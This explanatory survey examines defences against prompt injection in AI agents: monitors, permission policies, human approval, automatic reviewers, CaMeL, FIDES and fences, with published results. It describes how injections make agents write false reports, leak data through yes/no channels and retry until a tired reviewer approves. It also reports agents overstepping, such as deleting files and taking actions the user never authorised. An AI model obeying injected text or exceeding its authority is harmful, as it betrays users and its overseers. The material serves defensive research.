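In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built a monitor of each kind and compared them with defences inside the prompt. They wrote 13 tasks for an agent with 12 tools. Five tools read data, and seven have effects, such as sending email or changing the target value of an industrial machine. One automatic judge scored every defence by whether the agent carried out anything that the user's request did not authorise. The judge ignored the defence's own verdicts.

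The researchers first tested the monitors' code without a language model, using 33 attack variants that would have done something unauthorised. The tool list let through 27 of them, the naive argument checks 18, and the checks on canonical arguments 6. The task-bound permissions, which also restricted where confidential data could go, let through 1.

They then ran the tasks with two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They tested each combination of model and defence on 156 attack episodes and 78 harmless ones. In these tests, each model also served as its own detector, prompted to classify text as an attack or not.

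| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model | Harmless tasks completed, 1.5B model | Harmless tasks completed, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Hardened prompt | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt and Spotlighting | 42% | 40% | 54% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| Tool list | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
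| Naive argument checks | 10% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
| Canonical argument checks | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1.3% | 7.7% | 71% | 99% |
| Task-bound permissions, Spotlighting and detector | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

With the strictest monitor in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the larger model in 84%. The monitor let through only 1.3% of attacks on the smaller model and 7.7% on the larger, so the protection came almost entirely from the rules rather than from the models' resistance. The monitor also helped the smaller model with ordinary work. Without it, that model made unauthorised calls in 40% of episodes that involved no attack.

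In the model runs, where the attacks did not vary how their arguments were written, the naive and canonical checks performed about equally well, although the naive ones had admitted three times as many variants in the code test. A company that tests its monitor only with ordinary injections could miss this weakness. In a simulation where the attacker had up to 25 attempts and tried different spellings, 85% of campaigns succeeded against the naive checks and 31% against the canonical ones.

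On the larger model, Spotlighting with the detector stopped all 156 attacks, a better result than the strictest monitor's. This contradicts the paper's simulation, which assumed that such defences weaken with repeated attempts and in which all of them eventually failed. But the real models faced only fixed attacks, none of them designed to get past the detector, so the result does not predict what an adaptive attacker would achieve. On the smaller model, the same combination let 10% of attacks through and reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 37%.

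### False reports and missing rules

All 14 attacks that passed the strictest monitor came from a single task, in which the agent had to write a report on a pressure reading and the injection made it write a false report. The user had authorised the tool and the report, and only the content was wrong. If the 156 episodes were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, this attack succeeded in all 12 of its episodes on the larger model. Further checks on arguments would not help, for the same reason that no monitor can ensure that an invoice summary gives the right bank account.

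The near-perfect result on the other 12 tasks is partly due to the experiment's design, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge. The strictest monitor's permissions were identical to the list of authorised actions that the judge used for scoring. The test shows what a complete and correct policy can achieve, but a company has no such list to copy its policy from.

The researchers estimated the effect of gaps in a policy by simulating a model that always obeys the attacker and removing rules at random. They scored the worst action in each run from 0 to 10, with 3 for writing a file, 5 for sending an email and 9 for changing a machine's settings. The average harm was 0.69 with every rule in place, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and 3.21 at 60%. Simulated human review halved the harm at 80%, but with no rules the harm was 10 under every defence. The exact values depend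 on the researchers' severity scale, but the general pattern is expected because an attacker who can try everything will find whichever rule is missing.

### Policies that a model writes for each task

A person can write the rules for an agent with a few fixed jobs, but an office assistant gets a different request every few minutes, and nobody can write a new policy for each. In the Progent system (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against that policy and refuses any call that no rule allows.

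Some tasks need permissions that are not clear from the user's request. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarising recent messages and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs permission to read email and post to Slack. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent receives both Alice's legitimate request and the injected one as tool-call results.

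Progent lets the model propose a new policy after each tool result, but an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, compares the proposal with the current policy. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, then a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The solver checks that the new policy allows no call that the old one refused. Limiting Slack messages to one recipient passes this test. Adding a permission to send email fails it and requires approval, even if the same update removes other permissions. Without approval, the agent's permissions therefore cannot grow, even if an attacker controls everything the model proposes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent's updates to relax the rules, and the solver's check prevents this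 unless the update is approved.

On AgentDojo's simulated agent tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks completed. However, the software automatically approved every request for wider permissions in this test, so the 1.0% measures how well the model wrote rules, not the guarantee about shrinking permissions. The rate was 2.5% when the initial policy was left unchanged. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this review would cause few interruptions.

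The guarantee also does not cover whether the initial policy was right. A model that misinterprets the request may grant too many permissions from the start, and Shi and colleagues note that an ambiguous request or a careless approval can have the same effect. Progent's scope excludes attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

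### Permissions that no attack happened to use

An attack success rate can be low because the model never proposed the attacker's call, even if the policy would have allowed it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk by testing defences on calls the agent had not made. For each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, it generated calls that the task did not need and recorded which ones each defence would allow.

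In one task, the user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment according to the landlord's notice, and the correct new amount is 1,200. Progent's policy allowed that amount, but it also allowed 0.01 and 12,000. A list of only the tools each task needed would have allowed every call the attacker required in 99 of 609 attacks. Progent's policies did so in 34 attacks, and a policy that allowed only the exact arguments in the benchmark's answers did so in 1.

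Progent's stricter rules did not reduce the share of ordinary tasks completed, which was 87.6% with and without Progent. AC4A, another system in which a model writes the policy, left 46 attacks possible and reduced completion from 86% to 51%. One policy can therefore allow more attacks than another and also block more ordinary tasks. These figures are for policies written by Claude Sonnet 5. With a smaller model, Progent left 36 attacks possible and reduced completion by 5 percentage points.

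Model-written policies also vary between runs. When Sharma and colleagues repeated a Progent run with identical requests, the verdict was the same for 92.5% of the calls they tested. Fixed code enforced each policy, but the model had written slightly different policies. A company that needs the same permissions every time should save a policy once someone has checked it and reuse it for similar tasks.

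### Translating written instructions into Cedar

Companies often have rules written in ordinary prose, in manuals or in an agent's system prompt. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that translates such rules into Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the service's general release on 3 March. The service works at a gateway between agents and their tools and refuses every call unless a policy permits it. A rule that forbids a call overrides any that permit it.

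AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop whose policy allows platinum customers a bulk discount on orders of 50 items or more, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's status comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter, but the number of items comes from the model's tool call. The rule can refuse a call that gives 40, but a manipulated model could write 50 for an order of 40. The discount tool should therefore check the number against the order itself.

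An administrator can describe a rule in English and have a model translate it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service checks each translation against the tools' descriptions and uses automated reasoning to find rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. For example, if the administrator meant that a customer must be either gold or platinum, but the model wrote that the customer must be both, the analysis would flag the rule because no customer can satisfy it.

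The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy, much as Progent's solver does. In another of AWS's examples, an editor changes the exception for limited-edition products so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The new policy permits more than the old one because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the edit looks like an added restriction.

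These checks find rules that make no sense, but they cannot detect when a sensible rule differs from what its author intended. Suppose a manager writes that the accounts assistant may email suppliers about their own invoices, and the model translates this as permission to email any address on the supplier list. The rule refers to a real tool, permits some calls and refuses others, and contradicts nothing, so it passes the checks. The monitor will then enforce it as written, which lets an injection send one supplier's prices to a competitor. Someone who knows the business has to read the rule and test it on calls that should pass and calls that should fail.

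In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tried automatic translation on a larger policy, a set of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. Another team had turned 23 of the rules into code by hand. In the automatic version, one model wrote Cedar rules, a conventional program checked them for errors and contradictions, and another model judged whether they matched the original meaning. These steps repeated until the rules passed. The result covered substantially more of the policy than the hand-coded rules did. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also added some restrictions that were in the other team's software but not in the written policy.

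They then applied the Cedar rules to recordings of earlier agent runs. In 300 runs of ordinary tasks, the 23 hand-coded rules had already prevented every violation they covered. The Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of these runs, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to change a record. Across the three versions of the agent's tools, the Cedar rules would have blocked 94–100% of ordinary runs that attempted a change. They would also have blocked every run that attempted a change in a set of adversarial tasks, but because they block nearly all attempted changes, this shows little about how well they distinguish hostile attempts from ordinary ones.

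The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before changing a record. Both are reasonable in a hospital. The runs were recordings, so the agents could not respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation and trying again. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether the translation was too strict or the agents were careless. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the rules covered, but did not test whether an agent could still do its work. They report from field tests that people tend to write overly restrictive policies for high-stakes uses, and warn that developers may then switch the protection off.

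Cedar also evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. A rule against sending external email after reading customer records, like Schneider's two-state monitor, works only if other software keeps the history and supplies it with each request. The history matters because steps that are each acceptable alone can add up to a compromise, as researchers reported in August 2026.

### Asking a person

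Suppose an email from a supplier asks the company to update the supplier's bank details, and the clerk tells the assistant to deal with it. The tool call's arguments don't show whether the request is genuine or fraudulent, but the monitor can hold the call and ask a person. This works only if the person thinks about the question, and people who have to answer many such questions often stop thinking about them.

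The largest test of this comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code traditionally asked users before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. The company had a research firm pay 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

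The testers had less to lose in an artificial environment than on their own computers, so real users may be more careful. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. Users were much more critical when Claude presented a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of such plans. An accounts assistant might do better to ask the clerk one question about a batch of payments than twenty about the individual steps.

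An attacker who controls the model can also get past a careful clerk by asking again after every refusal. If the clerk has an independent 90% chance of recognising each harmful request, the chance that at least one of n requests gets through is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 10% for one request, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who also gets tired. They set the chance of catching a harmful request at:

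h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k

Here L is the average number of approval requests in a harmless task, and k counts the earlier requests and attacks. With L at 0.6, the reviewer catches 74% of harmful requests at first but only 36% once k reaches 10. The researchers assumed these numbers and did not test them on people.

Their remedy is a fixed approval budget. After a set number of approval requests in one run, ordinary code refuses any more without asking the reviewer. The table shows the simulated effect when a reviewer is the only defence against a model that the attacker fully controls.

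| Requests allowed per run | Runs with a severe harmful action | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 98% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

A budget helps considerably, but allowing even a single request leaves a 17% chance of serious harm. When the strictest monitor screened requests before the reviewer, it refused every severe action, so none occurred at any budget. An attacker could also use up the budget so that the clerk's legitimate request is refused, which wastes the clerk's time but does not release any data.

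The simulation also suggests which calls to send to a person. Asking for approval of the most dangerous types of action added nothing to the strictest monitor, which already blocked all unauthorised actions of those types. Asking about permitted actions after the agent had read untrusted text, which requires taint tracking, cut the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 and required 0.57 requests per harmless task. This result assumes that the reviewer can usually recognise false content. A clerk asked to approve a report with a wrong account number can spot the error only by looking up the right number.

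### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by letting a model make most of the approval decisions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic's auto mode first applies fixed rules. These allow edits inside the project's folder and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, without review. A classifier based on a Claude model reviews the rest, including commands and web requests.

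The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. An attacker's text in a web page therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and a manipulated agent's explanations cannot influence its decision. However, the classifier sometimes lacks information it needs. If a user asks to cancel "my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. A separate detector scans tool results for injections and adds a warning to the agent's input.

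The review has two stages. A fast filter, set to be cautious, answers only yes or no. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about it at greater length before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

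The overeager actions came from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, for example by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. There were only 52 of them, so a 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not authorised the agent to overwrite the project's history.

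After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and hands over to the user. Like an approval budget, this fixed limit prevents a manipulated agent from trying variations until one passes. If no user is available, the program ends.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan. A downloaded project's settings cannot turn off the checks, and if they are written to do so, the session starts in manual mode.

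Anthropic justified the change with the study of paid testers, in which auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers caught 13.6%. The testers caught six commands that auto mode had allowed, so adding a reviewer like them after the classifier would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. This compares the classifier with people who click through approval prompts out of habit. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

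Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 injection scenarios, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so the test could hardly show any benefit from the classifier. The effect of automatic review was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the Codex agent's own reviewer reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attackers had optimised their texts against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to any of the systems tested.

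Independent tests have been less favourable. Sharma and colleagues found that auto mode would have allowed 74 of 581 attacks on AgentDojo, or 13%, compared with 16% for a simple tool list. It reduced task completion by only 3.4 percentage points. One reason for these results is that auto mode blocks actions that look dangerous or unauthorised, while a least-privilege policy blocks everything the task does not need. AgentDojo's banking and travel tasks are also very different from the coding work auto mode was designed for.

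### What an automatic reviewer needs to be told

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three automatic reviewers on 128 software maintenance tasks with deliberately vague instructions. For example, a user asks the agent to delete old files for certain projects without saying that colleagues' files are off limits. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, Codex's approved 93%, and Qwen Code's, from a similar agent, approved 80%. The reviewers also blocked 10% to 37% of the legitimate actions.

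The samples were small, with 24 such actions for Claude Code, and the verdicts were unstable. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions, Claude Code's reviewer approved 10 one time and 16 another. Using a stronger model did not reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to cut Claude Code's misses to one, but only because it refused to answer at the reasoning stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. It also blocked many more legitimate actions.

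The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of earlier tool calls. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's reviewer now missed 8%, Codex's missed 20–26% in two runs and Qwen Code's missed 20%. False alarms fell to 2–3%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no actions outside those limits in 384 runs.

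Some of the remaining errors came from how the reviewers used the information they were given. In one Codex run, the reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A few lines of ordinary code could refuse every action with a low authorisation rating, whatever its risk. Reviewers that received only the tool call also struggled when the call identified a job by number, because the owner's name was in an earlier result they had not seen.

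Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the benchmark's answers, so the sentences were complete and correct. Real users would forget some limits and state others wrongly. The tests also included no attacker who adapted to the reviewer. Still, the results show that an automatic reviewer depends on a written policy almost as much as a monitor does. The company using the accounts assistant could state, in settings that apply to every request, which records each clerk may change and which suppliers the assistant may write to.

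## Controlling what untrusted data can influence

Suppose a supplier emails to ask why a payment is late, and the clerk tells the assistant to reply. The supplier's message also contains a hidden instruction, which leads the assistant to include another customer's bank details in the reply, written in invisible characters. The monitor allows the reply because the policy for this task permits one email to that supplier.

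An attacker can also corrupt a value that the assistant needs. If the clerk asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in the meeting notes, anyone who can write in those notes can try to substitute their own address. If they succeed, the assistant takes exactly the steps the clerk wanted but sends the contract to the attacker. A rule that allowed only known addresses would stop this, but it would also stop the clerk from writing to a new contact.

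A monitor that examines one call at a time cannot distinguish these calls from harmless ones, because it lacks information about where the contents came from and what led the model to make the call. Designers therefore try to protect both the agent's control flow (the choice and order of its actions) and its data flow (the path values take from one action to the next).

### Planning before reading

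An agent can protect its control flow by choosing its actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written. One such design is the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023 and revisits in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but outside text never enters its prompt. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, ordinary code stores the summary under a name such as $email-summary-1. The privileged model can then write a command to display $email-summary-1 without receiving its contents.

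*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) generalises this idea into the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
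|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Make the model pick the wrong action, if the text is in the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any results | Change the arguments, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about its own document |
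| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside text, and the planning model handles its answers by name only | Corrupt those answers |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer | Act through whatever text remains |

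Map-reduce suits some accounting work well, such as collecting this month's invoices. The agent has a separate model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. Another model then emails the matching files to the accounting department. An attacker can write a file that causes the model to label it an invoice, but they could also have got a file sent to accounting by submitting a real invoice.

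A fixed list of tools offers less protection if the tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

For an email and calendar assistant, they expect a fixed plan to reduce usefulness only slightly, because the right sequence of actions rarely depends on what outsiders write. The plan still needs some flexibility. For example, if a user wants to tell all regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant must send one message per person, but the planner doesn't yet have their names. A fixed plan also doesn't solve the opening example. "Read the email, find the information, reply" is the right plan, but an injection can still change what the reply contains.

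### CaMeL, line by line

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), protects both control flow and data flow. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model receives this request, without the email, and writes a short program:

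```
message = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's address?", message, returns=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body="We are meeting tomorrow")
```

The program is in a restricted form of Python, a language that models already write well. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs it line by line and records where every value came from.

The first line fetches the email. The interpreter stores the email's text with labels that record its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. The second line gives the text to the quarantined model, which must return a string formatted as an email address. The interpreter labels this address as derived from the email, so the address is also treated as untrusted.

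Before executing the third line, the interpreter runs the email policy, a small Python function that receives the proposed arguments with their labels and allows or denies the call. In Willison's example, the policy permits an email only if the recipient is trusted. A reminder to an address the user trusts goes out at once, and for any other address the system can ask the user whether to send it.

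Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it has no tools, and the interpreter will treat its output only as an address. The injection cannot add a fourth line to the program, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. In Willison's original design, the reminder would then have gone to the attacker, a flaw Willison had not noticed until the CaMeL paper described it. In CaMeL, the label on the address records its origin, and the policy stops the message or refers it to the user.

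The split can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that provides the planning model then never receives the emails.

### What "provable" covers

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks "with provable security", compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The claim is that untrusted text cannot change which calls the program contains, and that no call runs unless its labels satisfy the policy. Both properties follow from how the interpreter works, regardless of what the models write. But Dongol points out that the CaMeL paper argues for security from the system's design and gives no formal proof.

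The argument holds only if the user's request, the planner and the tools can all be trusted. If a user pastes text from a hostile website into the request, the privileged model reads it and may follow instructions in it. The labels and policies must also be correct, and somebody has to write and maintain them. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that this burdens users. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

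The guarantee does not cover the content of a text, so a summary can still contain a false bank account number. The label could stop a later payment to that account, but not if a clerk copies the number by hand.

Labels can also miss information that leaks through a choice, as in the earlier example of an email that ends with "Kind regards" or "Best wishes". Dongol constructs such a case for CaMeL-style labels. A program asks the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, then sends an outsider 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are constants from the program, so they carry no private label and every call passes the check. But if the quarantined model also has the user's private notes, an injection can make its answer depend on them, and the outsider learns one bit. CaMeL's strict mode, which is designed to close this channel, also labels values with the conditions that led to them,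 but Dongol's proofs cover only the normal mode.

CaMeL's performance depends heavily on the planner. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran it on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and without any attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the failures, the program ran but did not do what the user had asked, and a stronger planner would probably have done better. Most of the other failures happened because the policy blocked legitimate work.

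Because the program is written in advance, software can also check all of it before any tool runs. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, does this by translating the program into a map of its possible states and using a model checker, a tool that examines every path through the map. It can therefore enforce rules that, by Schneider's result, no run-time monitor can. For example, a rule can require a security team's agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planner, which then tries to repair the program.

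In a test on seven unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, although the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL cannot express. Because CaMeLoT checks plans before they run, it could reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The other six depended on facts available only at run time, such as who can read a shared file.

### FIDES and its labels

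*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that tracks labels without requiring a complete program at the start. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

Each value has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the value. When the agent combines values x and y, the result is untrusted if either of them is, and

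readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES then applies two basic rules to tool calls:

- A call with serious consequences, such as a payment, may run only if untrusted data influenced neither the decision to make it nor its arguments.
- A call that sends data d to a set of recipients R may run only if R ⊆ readers(d), meaning that every recipient may already read the data.

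Under the rule about recipients, an injection can still trigger a message, but the message can contain only what its recipients were entitled to read. The rule would have stopped the reply at the start of this section, because the supplier is not allowed to read another customer's bank details. The rule about decisions can be looser for some arguments. A company might require the recipient of a message to come from a trusted source but let the message itself quote a web page.

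Sometimes the planner needs information from untrusted text before it can continue. Suppose the user asks the assistant to create a calendar event if any of the last three emails requests a meeting. The planner can ask a quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer and read only that. A yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, so a company may decide to let the agent keep using its tools. A second query then puts the meeting details into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text. An attacker can still put a false event in the calendar.

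Costa and colleagues prove that such labels can enforce explicit secrecy, which prevents confidential data from flowing directly to places an attacker can observe. Explicit secrecy does not cover what an attacker infers from the agent's choice of calls, so the leak in Dongol's yes-or-no example remains possible.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With its rules switched off, FIDES let through 21, because the planner could still choose to read the contents of a variable. With the rules on, the researchers counted no successful injections. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three, but the researchers excluded cases where the rules had blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the attack only altered some text. They had also labelled as untrusted every data field that any attack in the benchmark used, so no attack could arrive in a field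 wrongly marked as safe. A company has to decide which fields to trust without knowing in advance which ones attackers will use.

The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
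| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The middle row shows how labels spread. An ordinary agent puts everything it reads into one conversation, so a single untrusted message makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the rules then block most of what the agent tries to do. Hiding the data in variables avoids much of this blocking but makes planning harder. GPT-4o, for example, often confused variable names. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

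### Withdrawing tools at the first untrusted read

A simpler defence, which Dongol calls a fence, does not label individual values. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor withdraws every tool that an attacker could misuse through an injection, as in Dongol's earlier example. The fence theorem covers every plan an agent might have.

The theorem compares the real agent with the reference agent described earlier, which never obeys untrusted text. Dongol calls this standard "relative security". Let s₁ and s₂ be two possible values of the user's private data. If some hostile email makes the real agent's visible messages differ between s₁ and s₂, the agent is secure only if some email, possibly a different one, also makes the reference agent's messages differ between them. Otherwise the injection has created a new leak.

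According to the theorem, an agent with a fence is secure in this sense for every plan and every wording of the attack, under these conditions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted.
- The monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call, at the latest when the first untrusted text arrives, and never gives any of them back.
- Each injection triggers a single call. If an injection can run a whole program, that program must also run in a sandbox that discards its changes, or it could overwrite a variable that the plan sends later.
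- The times at which the model obeys do not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing, and a refused call leaves no visible trace.
- The run eventually ends. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model must not go on obeying injections for ever.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. They differ only when the model follows an injected instruction and requests an extra call. The monitor blocks the call, nothing visible happens, and the reference agent waits. Both agents then continue with the same step of the plan, so the attacker receives the same messages from both in response to the same email. As a result, a fenced agent also avoids the weakness in Dongol's standard that the earlier secret-guessing example revealed.

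The fence's position matters. In three of Dongol's examples, the agent can send messages and its plan includes a separate step that locks the sending tool.

| Example | Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle fence | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Early fence | Lock, read the email, read a secret | Nothing |

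The middle fence can still leak private data. The agent has not yet read the new secret when the email arrives, but it may retain private data from an earlier session, and the model can send that data before the fence withdraws the tool. A monitor that withdraws the tool as part of reading the email leaves no time for this.

An assistant that handles emails all day needs its tools restored for each new task. If the monitor restores them while the previous email is still in the prompt, the model can follow an injection in that email using the restored permissions. Dongol proves that restoring the tools is safe, under the same conditions, if the application first starts a new session that clears everything the model retained from untrusted text.

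A fenced assistant cannot answer an email after reading it, but user approval is one way to restore this ability. Suppose the clerk approves "one email". An injection can use that approval to send private data, and the monitor will then refuse the clerk's real reply because the approval has been used up. If the clerk instead approves the exact recipient and text, an injection can send only the message the clerk already wanted to send. The timing of that message can still leak information, as described earlier. When a task allows it, the agent can also send its one permitted message before it reads anything untrusted, so no permission remains for an injection to use.

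Dongol's framework covers only leaks, so it does not address hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent delete a file or pay an invoice without revealing anything. It also excludes side channels, systems of several agents, planners that misunderstand the user, and tools whose answers depend on the question, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The most important exclusion for designers is the ordinary agent whose model picks every call after reading the last result. Such an agent has no plan made before it first reads untrusted data, so the framework has no reference agent to compare it with.

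### When the next step depends on the text

Some tasks cannot be planned in advance. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls will complete it whatever the data contains. Sending the latest three emails to a colleague is data-independent. Carrying out the tasks on a to-do list is not, because the planner has to read the list to know which tools it needs. A program written in advance can include branches for foreseeable situations, but it cannot follow instructions the planner has not read.

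This matters more for some kinds of work than for others. In AgentDojo, 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks depend on the data in this way, compared with about 43% for banking and Slack. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and follow what it says. FIDES's rules block most of these tasks, as intended, because the same file could contain an attacker's instructions.

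*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its calls freely and restricts only where the values of sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, may come from. Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and sets a rule for each of these arguments. The rule may require the value to come from the request itself. It may also accept a source that the user named and the system can authenticate, such as a signed email from a particular supplier, or a protected record, such as the log of past payments. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code checks that the value appears in full in one of the accepted sources.

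If the clerk asks the assistant to pay the amount in Alice's email, the check would accept a figure from Alice's authenticated message but reject the same figure from a stranger's email that claims to be from Alice. Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write never reaches an argument guarded in this way. This holds however the attack is worded, because the check doesn't use a model to evaluate the text.

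They compared ROPE with other defences on AgentDyn, another set of simulated agent tasks, using GPT-4o-mini. ROPE completed 36.7% of the tasks when not under attack, and attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time. An undefended agent completed 46.7%, but nearly half of the attacks on it succeeded. Progent, the system from the previous section in which a model writes the policy, lost no tasks in its developers' AgentDojo test but completed only 6.7% here. A policy that works well on one set of tasks can therefore be much too strict for another.

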